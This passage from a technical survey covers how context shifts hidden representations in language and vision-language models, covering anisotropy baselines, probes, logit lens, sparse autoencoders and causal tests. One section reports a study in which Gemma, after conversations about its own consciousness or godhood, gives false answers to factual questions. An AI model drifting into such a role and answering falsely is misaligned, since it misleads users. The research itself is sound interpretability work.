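How crowded the vectors are (their anisotropy) depends heavily on the model. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the fixed starting vectors of six recent language models and found about sixty times more anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most anisotropic model. Crowding also depends on the kind of input. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found strong anisotropy in wav2vec2, a speech model. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured cosines among image tokens, among caption tokens, and between the two groups, averaging over sixteen combinations of vision-language model and dataset.

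| Vectors compared | Average cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | Timkey and van Schijndel |
| Random words, GPT-2, last layer | 0.89 | Timkey and van Schijndel |
| Random words, XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | Timkey and van Schijndel |
| Random speech vectors, wav2vec2 | 0.46 | *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* |
| Image tokens with one another | 0.33 | *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* |
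| Caption tokens with one another | 0.10 | *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* |
| Image tokens with caption tokens | 0.02 | *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* |

A cosine of 0.5 between two uses of a word would therefore be unremarkable in BERT's eleventh layer but would indicate close similarity among caption tokens. We also need one baseline from word tokens and another from patch tokens before we can compare a word's self-similarity with a patch's.

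Another approach is to subtract each word's average vector from its hidden state. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, treat a hidden state as the sum of the word's average vector over a large body of text and a remainder that depends on the particular context. Their results also show when in training the remainder becomes important. They took versions of the language model Pythia from different stages of training and replaced every attention head (a unit that carries out one attention operation) with its average behaviour, so that attention was no longer tailored to the context. Early in training, this had little or no effect on performance on real text at any of the three model sizes. The altered models began to do worse than the originals around the stage when such models learn to continue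 patterns from earlier in the text.

### Ambiguous words in current models

Scott and colleagues measured how the representations of an ambiguous word's two uses separate and later converge in newer models. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the two uses rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 0.48 to 0.55, then fell back to 0.48. This complicates Ethayarajh's finding that words become steadily more context-specific with depth, although Ethayarajh sampled words of every kind, while Scott and colleagues sampled only ambiguous ones.

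Scott and colleagues used raw cosines without a baseline. They cite evidence that crowding in models of this type peaks in the middle layers. In that case, the true distances in those layers would be larger than the measured ones, which would strengthen their result. But *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that in Llama models the similarity between words was fairly stable in the central layers and rose again towards the end. If that also holds for the models Scott and colleagues studied, some of the late convergence is general crowding. A baseline for each layer would show how much, if any.

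They did include a control for word order, comparing "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat", where its position and grammatical role change but its sense does not. In Llama's middle layers, these changes alone moved the word's representation by a median distance of 0.22, compared with 0.55 for ambiguous words.

This does not prove that the extra distance reflects sense, because the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the sentences for the two meanings share very few. One of their pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Under a causal mask, the only context available to "bank" in the first sentence is "The", so its vector cannot contain any information about the river. Something else must separate it from the other "bank". A stricter control would use one word in the same sense in two sentences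 that differ as much as those two do. Braun and colleagues were more careful about this, always putting the clue before the word in their sentences with two seals and running each pair of meanings in both orders so that position could not explain the result.

### Words that take on a new role

Context can also give a word a role it never had in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged common, unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a four-by-four grid that the model was not shown. They generated a long list of words by moving at random from each word to one of its neighbours, and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B to continue. At each stage, the researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation.

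As the list grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring. The summed squared distance between neighbouring words, called the Dirichlet energy, reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise rapidly. The pattern remained after standardisation but was noisier. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to fit the meaning set by the context, and that this lets it perform the task.

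A word's representation can keep its old meaning when context adds a new one. When they put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two main directions still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the scrambled order. A measure based only on the two main directions would have missed the change.

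ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a simpler explanation. Some attention heads copy information about the previous word into the current position. Others find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict the words that followed them. Because consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, these two kinds of head can produce valid steps without any map of the grid. The copying would also produce the grid-like plot as a side effect, because it adds information about the preceding neighbour to each word's vector. Averaging a word's vectors over many occurrences then mixes in information about all of its neighbours.

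A toy calculation supports this. Take sixteen random vectors e_i, one for each word, and add to each the average of its neighbours N(i) on the grid:

ẽ_i = e_i + 1/|N(i)| · Σ_{j∈N(i)} e_j

The random vectors show no structure when plotted, but after this single step they form a clear grid. The real model behaved similarly. Disabling the 32 heads that most strongly attend to the previous word destroyed the grid in the plot and cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.30. Disabling the 32 main pattern-matching heads cut accuracy to 0.40 but left the grid intact. Disabling 32 random heads reduced accuracy only to about 0.85.

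The second result matters most because it shows that an intact grid in the word vectors is not enough for the model to do the task well. The simpler account still doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only after many words, when the previous-word heads are active from the start. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two different graphs and found both structures in the hidden states at the same time, in separate sets of directions. When they replaced late-layer hidden states with those from another run, the preference for one graph transferred almost fully. They concluded that the model both copies local transitions and infers the overall structure.

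A model may be unable to use the grid for anything else, whatever produces it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2. After the walk, they added a few examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked the models to apply it to a new case. On the four-by-four grid, the models answered correctly about 40% of the time. When the prompt instead listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The words' representations also matched the grid less closely when the words reappeared in the examples, so a word can evidently lose part of a role it took on earlier in the same prompt.

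Conversely, a model can behave correctly even when a word's representation does not move between contexts. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) gave image generators word vectors that contained no information from the neighbouring words. The generators could still often distinguish prompts that used the same words in a different order. When the vectors included each word's position, the images matched the prompt at least as well as a comparison image in about 65% of cases for most models, compared with 70 to 90% for ordinary contextual vectors. The generators evidently computed much of the context themselves.

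### The same "yes" at different points in a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the words "Yes" and "No". They asked Gemma 3 27B a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences), supplied one of the two answers, and recorded the hidden state at the answer. They repeated this at later points in a conversation, keeping the question and answer the same so that only the earlier conversation varied.

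To interpret the movement, they first looked for a direction that separated true answers from false ones on general questions, mostly about basic science. Such a direction might only track which answer the model is likely to give, so they included cases where the user declared an "opposite day" and wanted false answers. They kept a direction that separated true from false in both settings.

Over a conversation in which an AI discussed its own consciousness, the vectors for answers to general questions stayed on the correct side of this direction. Those for answers to questions about consciousness switched sides, with the factual answers now towards the false end. A conversation in which the model talked about chakras and came to describe itself as a god had the same effect. The answers the model gave also changed, with its accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only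 from 99% to 95% on general questions.

Lampinen and colleagues had scripted both conversations, but the results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies. When a script had two copies of a model argue over whether they were conscious, the vectors switched back and forth with each speaker. Two science-fiction stories, one about a language model that gains consciousness and one about a civilisation inside the sun, had a much weaker effect on the answers to questions about them. The shift was smaller in the 12-billion-parameter model and slight in the 4-billion one. The researchers suggest that the model is playing a role and advise against describing the shift as a change of belief.

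These results tie the movement to a named property, which distance alone cannot do. But they depend on the direction keeping its meaning, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that it may not. A direction that separates true statements from false ones in a short exchange may separate something else after ten turns of conversation about chakras. The measurement also comes after the answer, so it cannot show whether the shift caused that answer.

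### Words with and without a picture

In a multimodal model, the context of a word can be an image. In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) ran ten vision-language models on questions from six datasets, once with the image and once without. At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the two runs' hidden states at the last prompt token. They divided the questions by whether removing the image changed the model's answer.

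The distance was about the same for both groups in the earlier layers, but from a certain layer on, it grew much more for the questions where the picture changed the answer. This happened in all sixty combinations of model and dataset. The gap began around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layers 20 to 22 in Gemma 3 4B. In three sizes of Gemma 3, it began about 60% of the way through the network.

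This result follows partly from how Long and colleagues formed the groups. The last token's final hidden state determines how the answer begins, so when the answer changes, the two vectors usually have to differ by the last layer. How late the difference appears is more informative. They also found that the average distance in the layers after the transition correlated with correct answers on a test of reliance on the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layers before the transition and 0.09 for the amount of attention to the image.

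Accuracy did not rise in proportion to distance. A method that makes Qwen2.5-VL-7B attend more to the image raised the average distance from 0.038 to 0.144, but raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.3%. The comparison also lacks a baseline. Removing a picture removes hundreds of tokens as well as the information in them, so an unrelated photograph might move the last token's representation almost as far.

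The last token is also a special case. It is the position that produces the answer, so its movement belongs to the read-out and does not tell us whether a word such as "bat" in the question has changed. To study individual words, we would have to compare the hidden states at each position. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines such a measure for every token t of a model's response, averaged over the L layers:

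D_t = 1/L · Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ,t(with image) − h_ℓ,t(without image)‖

This formula uses ordinary distance instead of the cosine, so changes in vector length also affect the result. Layers with longer vectors will tend to dominate the average, much as rogue dimensions dominate the cosine.

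## Measuring what changed, and choosing the baseline

Cosine similarity and distance measure how far context moved a vector, but they don't show whether it moved towards "duck" or in some other direction. Rogue dimensions can also distort these measurements, for patches as well as words. When Abhinandan and colleagues mapped how much a question placed before a photograph moved each patch, standardisation cut the relative variation between patches about tenfold, from 6.8 to 0.69. Researchers can instead measure a specific property in a vector using several methods, but each can give a convincing result for the wrong reason.

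### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from hidden states. To build one for ducks, we would run the model on many clear drawings of ducks and rabbits, record a patch's hidden state h in each, and fit weights w and an offset b so that the score

s(h) = w · h + b

is high for ducks and low for rabbits. We could then apply the probe to the duck-rabbit's bill in two contexts and compare the scores.

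A probe may succeed by memorising its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving every word a random part-of-speech tag, the same wherever the word occurs, and training probes to predict these tags. A probe can do this only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On vectors from ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on real tags.

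The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy fell substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so low selectivity may partly reflect vectors that identify each word clearly.

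In a study of context, the greater risk is that the probe learns to recognise the text. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, trained probes to detect requests that are unsafe given a particular picture, such as asking how to serve spoiled food. The probes used the model's representation of the last token of the prompt, which can draw on both the picture and the request. On pairs of opposite requests about the same photograph, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe scored 0.96 when a plain grey image replaced every photograph, so the wording alone was enough to tell the requests apart. Repeating an experiment with a grey image is an easy way to check for this problem.

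Zhang and colleagues then built groups of four cases in which neither the picture nor the text alone is enough to identify the unsafe case. Each group combines a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe the scene and a request to act on it, and only acting on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the picture or only the text can rank the unsafe case first in at most half the groups. The probe did so in 95.8%, but a probe given separately encoded vectors for the picture and the request, side by side, did so in 93.0%. This second probe could do so by adding one point for a hazardous scene and one for a request to act, since only the unsafe case gets both. Reading two properties from a vector therefore does not show that the model has combined them.

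A change in a fixed probe's score is ambiguous too. It shows that the vectors moved along w, but we have to retrain the probe to find out whether the property became easier or harder to read. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on complete prompts, kept it fixed, and replaced the requests with neutral filler or with requests from other examples. On public test sets, 6% to 32% of the probe's decisions flipped. Yet new probes trained without the requests ranked the dangerous cases at least as well in 15 of 16 settings, so the requests had added no useful information. Decisions can flip anyway because almost any change of input shifts the average score, which can push cases over the decision threshold.

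### Projection onto a concept direction

Song and colleagues measured colour and shape without training a classifier. For a property a, such as "red", they computed a *concept direction* at each layer:

V_a = (μ_a − μ_all) / ‖μ_a − μ_all‖

Here μ_a is the mean hidden state of patches from red objects, and μ_all is the mean for all objects. The projection h · V_a measures how strongly a patch's vector points towards "red". They calculated the means from 1,000 images with no text before them, so the wording of a prompt could not affect the direction. They also used a separate direction for each of the sixteen patches in an object and averaged the sixteen projections.

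A difference of means picks up anything that tends to accompany the property. If most of the ducks we use are on water, the "duck" direction will partly be a "water" direction. The projection also grows when a vector pointing partly along V_a gets longer without changing direction. If context adds the same shift to every patch, all their projections change by the same amount, unless the shift is perpendicular to V_a.

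It matters that the direction comes from image patches, because a "duck" direction computed from the word "duck" might measure something in the patches that does not affect the model's output. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tried to change LLaVA-NeXT's output about a picture by adding directions to its patch vectors. Directions computed from pictures of two classes worked, but those computed from the words for the same classes did no better than random ones.

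### Tables of similarities

*Representational similarity analysis* describes a representation by the distances between the responses to every pair of inputs, so it does not require a direction (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). Because it uses only these distances, researchers can compare layers, models and even brains whose vectors have nothing else in common.

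Song and colleagues applied this to 36 images, one for each combination of six shapes and colours. They ran the model once with a question about shape and once with a question about colour, averaged each object's patches, and made a 36-by-36 table of cosines between objects for each question. They then correlated each table with an ideal table that has a 1 wherever two objects share a shape and a 0 elsewhere, and did the same for colour. Of the 630 pairs of different images, 90 share a shape and 90 share a colour.

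Subtracting one question's table from the other's gives a *difference matrix*, which shows the pairs that moved closer together or further apart when the question changed. This comparison is necessary because one property can dominate the tables whatever the question. In Song and colleagues' data, shape fitted the tables better than colour did even when the question was about colour.

If context rotated all 36 vectors in the same way, the table would not change, even though every vector had moved. Adding the same large vector to all of them would raise every cosine but leave the differences between the objects unchanged. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, showed that a standard way of estimating brain activity from noisy scans also produces false structure in the table. Researchers can read hidden states without that estimation step, but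 a poor choice of pictures can have a similar effect. If all the ducks in a set face left and all the rabbits face right, the table may separate them only by the way they face.

### Turning vectors into words

The *logit lens* applies the last step of a language model to an earlier layer. Normally the model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix O, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the probabilities of the next token. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, write the logit lens as the same operation on the hidden state h_ℓ after layer ℓ:

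p(token | h_ℓ) = softmax(O h_ℓ)

For the bill of the duck-rabbit, we could add up the probabilities of "duck", "bird" and similar tokens in each of two contexts and compare the totals. This needs no training, but it assumes that an earlier layer uses the same format as the final layer.

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption often fails for image patches. In the early layers of the nine models trained for its main experiment, the logit lens gave a word that matched the picture for fewer than a quarter of patches. A patch that seems to turn into "duck" at layer 25 may therefore have contained duck-related information much earlier. The logit lens also tends to give the next word rather than the current one. For a picture of the printed word "couch", it produced the plausible continuations "es" and "potato", so a duck patch might produce "ling".

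LatentLens compares an image patch with words in context. It runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores hidden states for the words from several layers. For each patch, it then finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. A patch of a church tower, for example, matched "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks. A separate AI model judged 68% of patches interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 24% for the logit lens, averaged over fifteen models and all the layers studied. Its judgments agreed substantially with those of human raters.

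LatentLens can fail when a few stored vectors are close to nearly everything. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced low scores in three widely used models to these "hub neighbours", which were the nearest match for most patches regardless of the picture. Standardising each dimension removed the problem and brought the scores to roughly 50–80% across all layers. They had not tested whether the descriptions relate to what the models do. The list of nearest captions is also a fragile measure of context's effect, because a tiny change in the patch's vector can change which caption comes first. It would be safer to choose some duck and rabbit captions in advance and track the patch's similarity to each.

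### Sparse autoencoder features

All the methods so far need a list of properties or words to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to find the properties itself, by rebuilding each hidden state x from a few items in a large dictionary of directions d_j:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

The autoencoder computes the activations z_j from x, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_j|. The first term penalises differences between x and its reconstruction x̂, and the second keeps most activations at or near zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies this design to image embeddings. Rajaram and colleagues trained autoencoders on both image and text tokens in LLaVA-NeXT. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, of which about five were active at a time. If one of these features responded to ducks, we could compare its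 activation at the bill in two contexts.

A feature that looks meaningful may not be one the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. In the more realistic version of the data, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

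A feature can also stop responding even though the property it tracks is still present. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature responds in place of a general one. A feature for words beginning with S may fail to respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" responds instead. If mentioning a pond caused a "mallard" feature to replace a "duck" feature, we might wrongly conclude that evidence of a duck had disappeared.

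The autoencoder can also be less accurate in contexts unlike its training data. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the image vectors in LLaVA-NeXT with the autoencoder's copies, accuracy on question-answering tests fell only slightly. When they replaced the text vectors as well, accuracy dropped to near chance. They suspect this happened because the autoencoder had trained on captions and simple instructions, whereas the tests used harder multiple-choice questions. Before comparing features across two contexts, we should check that the copies are equally accurate in both.

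### The comparisons a claim needs

A change in any of these measures means little until we know what else would have produced it. The table shows how six comparisons apply to the duck-rabbit.

| Comparison | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same context twice | Run the same prompt and picture again | The noise floor: differences caused by rounding or software |
| A different input in the same context | A clear duck and a clear rabbit after the same text | The ceiling: how large a real difference in content is |
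| Irrelevant text of equal length | A remark about train times | The effect of having any text there |
| Misleading text | A remark about a rabbit before a clear duck | How far text can push the measure against the picture |
| An absent concept | The patch's projection on "teapot" | Whether the measure rises for everything |
| An unrelated patch | A square of blank paper | The shift that the text gives to every patch |

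The noise floor can be exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues swapped one request for another of the same length and measured the largest resulting change in the patch vectors. The change was 0.0 when the image came first, as the causal mask requires, and 155.7 when the request came first. The second value is clearly above the floor, but we can't call it large or small without a ceiling, because some dimensions have much larger values than others.

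Wu and colleagues compared English sentences with their Chinese translations, using the average cosine similarity of mismatched pairs as the baseline. For patches, the corresponding baseline is a pair of different pictures in the same context.

Irrelevant text used as a baseline should match the real cue in both form and length. Replacing a question with a statement removes the task as well as the topic. Equal length keeps the image at the same position in the sequence, so an effect of position isn't mistaken for an effect of content.

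The patch chosen as unrelated may not be entirely unrelated. After the vision encoder, a patch of blank paper can contain information about the animal beside it, so its change may include some of the effect we want to measure. A patch from a separate picture, placed after the same text, avoids this problem but is less closely matched.

### Why "the image alone" is a mixed baseline

The obvious comparison is between a patch after some text and the same patch when the model receives only the image. But this combines two effects, which we can separate by adding a neutral text of the same length:

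h(cue) − h(alone) = [h(neutral) − h(alone)] + [h(cue) − h(neutral)]

The first bracket is the effect of having any text before the image, and only the second depends on the cue's content. If the cue and the neutral text are both questions, the second bracket isolates the effect of the topic. If the cue is a question and the neutral text is a statement, the second bracket also includes the effect of having a task.

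Standing instructions can change the patch vectors much more than a question does. In Abhinandan and colleagues' measurements, the instructions alone lowered the average cosine to 0.91, and adding a question before the image lowered it only to 0.86. For the living-room photograph with the television and the cat, they subtracted the image-alone vectors from the patch vectors under each of the two questions. The two shifts were 92–96% the same, and only about 5% of each depended on which question was asked.

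They attribute the shared part to the presence of a question, but the standing instructions came before both questions and presumably account for some of it. The exact share comes from one photograph and may not be typical. Still, anyone who compared only the cat question with the image alone could easily have mistaken the whole shift for an effect of asking about cats.

An image alone is also unusual because its first patch is at or near the start of the sequence, where rogue dimensions respond strongly.

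### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. We put two texts of equal length before the duck-rabbit, first a remark about a desk and then a remark about a pond. At one layer, the projection of the bill patch on "duck" rises from 1.5 to 2.6. The projection of a patch of blank paper rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The patch-specific effect is

(2.6 − 1.5) − (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6

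Almost half of the rise at the bill also occurred where there was no animal, so a general shift towards pond-related content better explains that part. The remaining 0.6 is specific to the bill.

To judge whether an effect of 0.6 is large, we need to compare it with the difference between a clear duck and a clear rabbit. Suppose that after the remark about the pond, the matching patch scores 3.5 on "duck" in a clear duck and 0.5 in a clear rabbit. The difference is 3.0, so the effect is a fifth of that. We should also repeat the calculation for an unrelated word, such as "teapot". If the bill patch's projection on "teapot" also rises by 0.6 more than the blank patch's, the remark has changed the bill patch in a way that isn't specific to ducks.

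The subtraction assumes that the text shifts both patches equally. The text might shift the blank paper more than the bill, and then we would subtract too much. One drawing and one pair of remarks are not enough to test this, so a real study would repeat the measurement over many drawings and wordings.

### Testing whether the change matters

A patch's vector can carry a new property that the model never uses. Rajaram and colleagues set all the patch vectors in LLaVA-NeXT to zero at one layer at a time. This ruined the model's descriptions in the early layers, but had a negligible effect on their coherence after layer 12. A description can be coherent but inaccurate, but a change that first appears in the patches at layer 20 of such a model may still have little chance of affecting the answer. Researchers have to intervene in the computation to find out whether it does.

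*Steering* adds a vector to a hidden state, h ← h + αv, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Song and colleagues took v from the average difference between an object's patches when a question was about that object and when it was not. Because a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt the output, they also tried random vectors of the same length. These sometimes turned a "yes" into a "no" or a count of one into zero, but only at high strengths, which the researchers excluded. Successful steering shows that the model's output responds to a direction, but not that an ordinary change of context moves the patches in that direction, or far enough to affect the output.

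*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that deleting the direction a probe reads usually leaves the information elsewhere in the representation, so the deletion is a weak test of whether the model needs that information. Suppose a vector stores a property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. In small models trained on simple tasks, new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked, for example 98.8% after the deletion compared with 98.7% before. A better test keeps deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, these deletions removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy on the task, while random deletions removed less than 3%.

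*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state with one from another run. We could take the bill's vector from the run with the pond and insert it into the run with the desk. If "duck" then becomes more likely, the difference between the two vectors is enough to affect the answer. Unlike steering, this tests a change that context produced. But it transfers everything in the vector, so a trace of the word "pond" could be responsible for the effect. It also combines states that would not normally occur together. Jiang warns that common software returns the last layer's hidden states after an extra normalisation step, so a vector recorded there may be in the wrong format for the place where the experimenter inserts it.

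*Freezing* keeps a patch's vector from changing after a certain layer. Song and colleagues froze the patches of the object in question from a chosen layer onwards and measured the model's preference for that object's colour over another object's. If the preference weakens, the later updates to those patches contributed to it. But freezing blocks every update, including those unrelated to the question, and gives later layers vectors in an earlier layer's format. Freezing the other object's patches in the same way would show how much of the weakening is a general effect of freezing.

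*Attention knockout* removes a connection between positions. Abhinandan and colleagues blocked the answer position's attention to the question at every layer, the way the causal mask blocks later positions. As a control, they blocked its attention to a random stretch of text of equal length. A drop in accuracy shows that the answer position was using the direct connection. If accuracy doesn't drop, the question may still have mattered, because tokens between the question and the answer may have already picked up its content and can pass it on. This knockout tests the read-out. To test the effect of contextual modulation, we would instead block the patches' attention to the text before them and leave the answer position's attention to that text intact.

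### When only the comparison depends on context

Sometimes a model's similarity judgements depend on context even though its representations do not. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues used a large collection of human choices in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (April 2026). In the original experiment, people saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each trial into sets of three, each containing the two chosen pictures and one rejected picture, with the central picture as context. The task was to predict the odd one out, which they took to be the rejected picture.

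In one example, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart, and the context picture shows a deer. A model that ignores the context groups the canoe and the cart as vehicles and rejects the dog. Humans rejected the canoe, which leaves the two pictures with animals.

To capture this, Born and colleagues first compute a vector for each picture separately with an existing vision encoder, then adjust and normalise it in a way that does not depend on the context. They calculate the similarity of pictures i and j in context c as

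s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

where x_i and x_j are the adjusted vectors. A small network produces the matrix A_c from the vector of the context picture, and learns to do so from about a million human judgements. The matrix determines which features count in the comparison.

For the encoders that earlier work had already adapted to human judgements, including context improved accuracy by up to a relative 15% over the same method without it. With one encoder, SigLIP, accuracy rose nine percentage points, from 59.5% to 68.5%. The relative gain reached 17.4% for the original version of SigLIP.

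An invented example shows why this is not evidence that the encoder represents the pictures differently. The two numbers in each vector stand for "animal" and "vehicle", so the horse and cart is (1, 1), the dog is (1, 0) and the canoe is (0, 1). If the deer gives "animal" a weight of 1 and "vehicle" a weight of 0.2, the horse and cart has a similarity of 1 with the dog and 0.2 with the canoe. A picture of a lorry might reverse the weights, making the horse and cart more similar to the canoe than to the dog, even though all three vectors stay the same.

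Born and colleagues also plot the vectors after the context has reweighted them, and the horse and cart moves towards the animals. The learned matrix, applied after the encoder, causes all of this movement. The encoder processes each picture separately, so its vector for the horse and cart is the same whether the context is a deer or a lorry.

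## How the rest of a picture changes the representation of one object

In most vision encoders, patches attend to one another, so the vector for a toaster can include information about the sink and the worktop before the language model receives anything. Vilas and colleagues measured how much an object's representation depends on its surroundings, using 2,392 object-scene pairs from 1,004 photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens, living rooms, coasts, forests, mountains and skylines. They gave LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B each object twice, once in the original photograph and once with everything else painted grey.

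### The same object in its scene and on grey

The models answered three multiple-choice questions about each picture: which of eight scenes it came from, whether that scene was indoors or outdoors, and which of eight objects it showed. On the scene question, replacing the background with grey cut LLaVA's accuracy from 96.2% to 58.6% and InternVL's from 97.0% to 53.4%. Guessing would give 12.5%. Many of the errors were reasonable, since a lamp, for example, may stand in a bedroom or a living room. When an answer counted as correct if the object appeared in that scene anywhere in the dataset, the scores on grey backgrounds rose to 85.5% and 84.7%. By the same standard, the models scored 90% and 95% when given the object's name and an uninformative average image vector, so the isolated object helped them less than its name did.

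For the patches that lay wholly inside the object, Vilas and colleagues then compared the two versions at every layer of the language model:

S_ℓ = 1/|P| · Σ_{p∈P} cos(h_ℓ,p(scene), h_ℓ,p(grey))

P is the set of patches, and h_ℓ,p is the hidden state of patch p after layer ℓ. The paper calls this average *representational stability*. A low value means that context strongly changes the patches' hidden states.

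Mean stability was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL. Stability rose with depth in LLaVA and fell in InternVL. Taken at face value, these trends mean that LLaVA's language model brought the two versions of an object closer together, while InternVL's moved them further apart.

### Why stable patches go with correct answers

Both models answered each of the three questions correctly more often when the object's patches were more stable. The gap was widest in the late layers of LLaVA and the middle layers of InternVL. Large objects contribute more patches to the average, which could make the measure more reliable for them, so Vilas and colleagues repeated the analysis with object size as a second predictor. The table shows how much one standard deviation of extra stability added to the log-odds of a correct answer, with the odds ratio in brackets.

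| Question | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Which scene | 0.487 (×1.6) | 0.465 (×1.6) |
| Indoors or outdoors | 1.017 (×2.8) | 0.567 (×1.8) |
| Which object | 0.728 (×2.1) | 0.910 (×2.5) |

If LLaVA has a 59% chance of answering correctly about the scene for one object, it has about a 70% chance for an otherwise similar object whose stability is one standard deviation higher.

Less contextual modulation goes with better answers, although context usually helps recognition. The explanation is presumably that the regression predicts the answers for objects shown on grey. Vilas and colleagues interpret stable objects as ones that carry enough scene information by themselves, which makes sense only if the model has to answer from the object alone. The models also made too few errors about the scene in the full photographs for a comparison to be very informative.

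When a toaster is shown on a grey background, the model has to infer the kitchen from the toaster alone. If the toaster's patch representations are much the same as they were in the photograph, they probably still contain whatever information they had about kitchens. If they have changed a great deal, some of that information may have been lost with the background. High stability would then identify objects that need little help from their surroundings, but it would not show that the surroundings do any harm. The relation could be different in full photographs, where the model can use the background.

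The correlation may also have other causes. A typical, clearly photographed toaster could produce stable patches and be easy to recognise, without one causing the other. In a separate analysis, scene accuracy on grey rose with how exclusively an object belonged to one kind of scene (log-odds of 0.78 for LLaVA and 0.70 for InternVL) and with how often it occurred there (0.54 and 0.45). The regression on stability did not control for either factor. Activation patching would test causation more directly, by inserting the object's vectors from the photograph into the run on grey and checking whether the answers improve.

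LLaVA named the object correctly in 62% of the photographs and 71% of the grey pictures, while InternVL's accuracy fell from 91% on the photographs to 76% on the grey pictures. LLaVA's gain may come from a clearer question rather than from removing the surroundings. For the grey pictures, the question described a single object with the background masked. For the photographs, it asked only for "the object category present in the image", without indicating which object was meant.

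### Scene labels in the patches

Vilas and colleagues applied the logit lens to the pictures on grey to test whether the patches contain any information about kitchens. At each layer, they averaged the three highest patch scores for the correct scene label. They then calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trial had a higher average than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUC is 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to accuracy.

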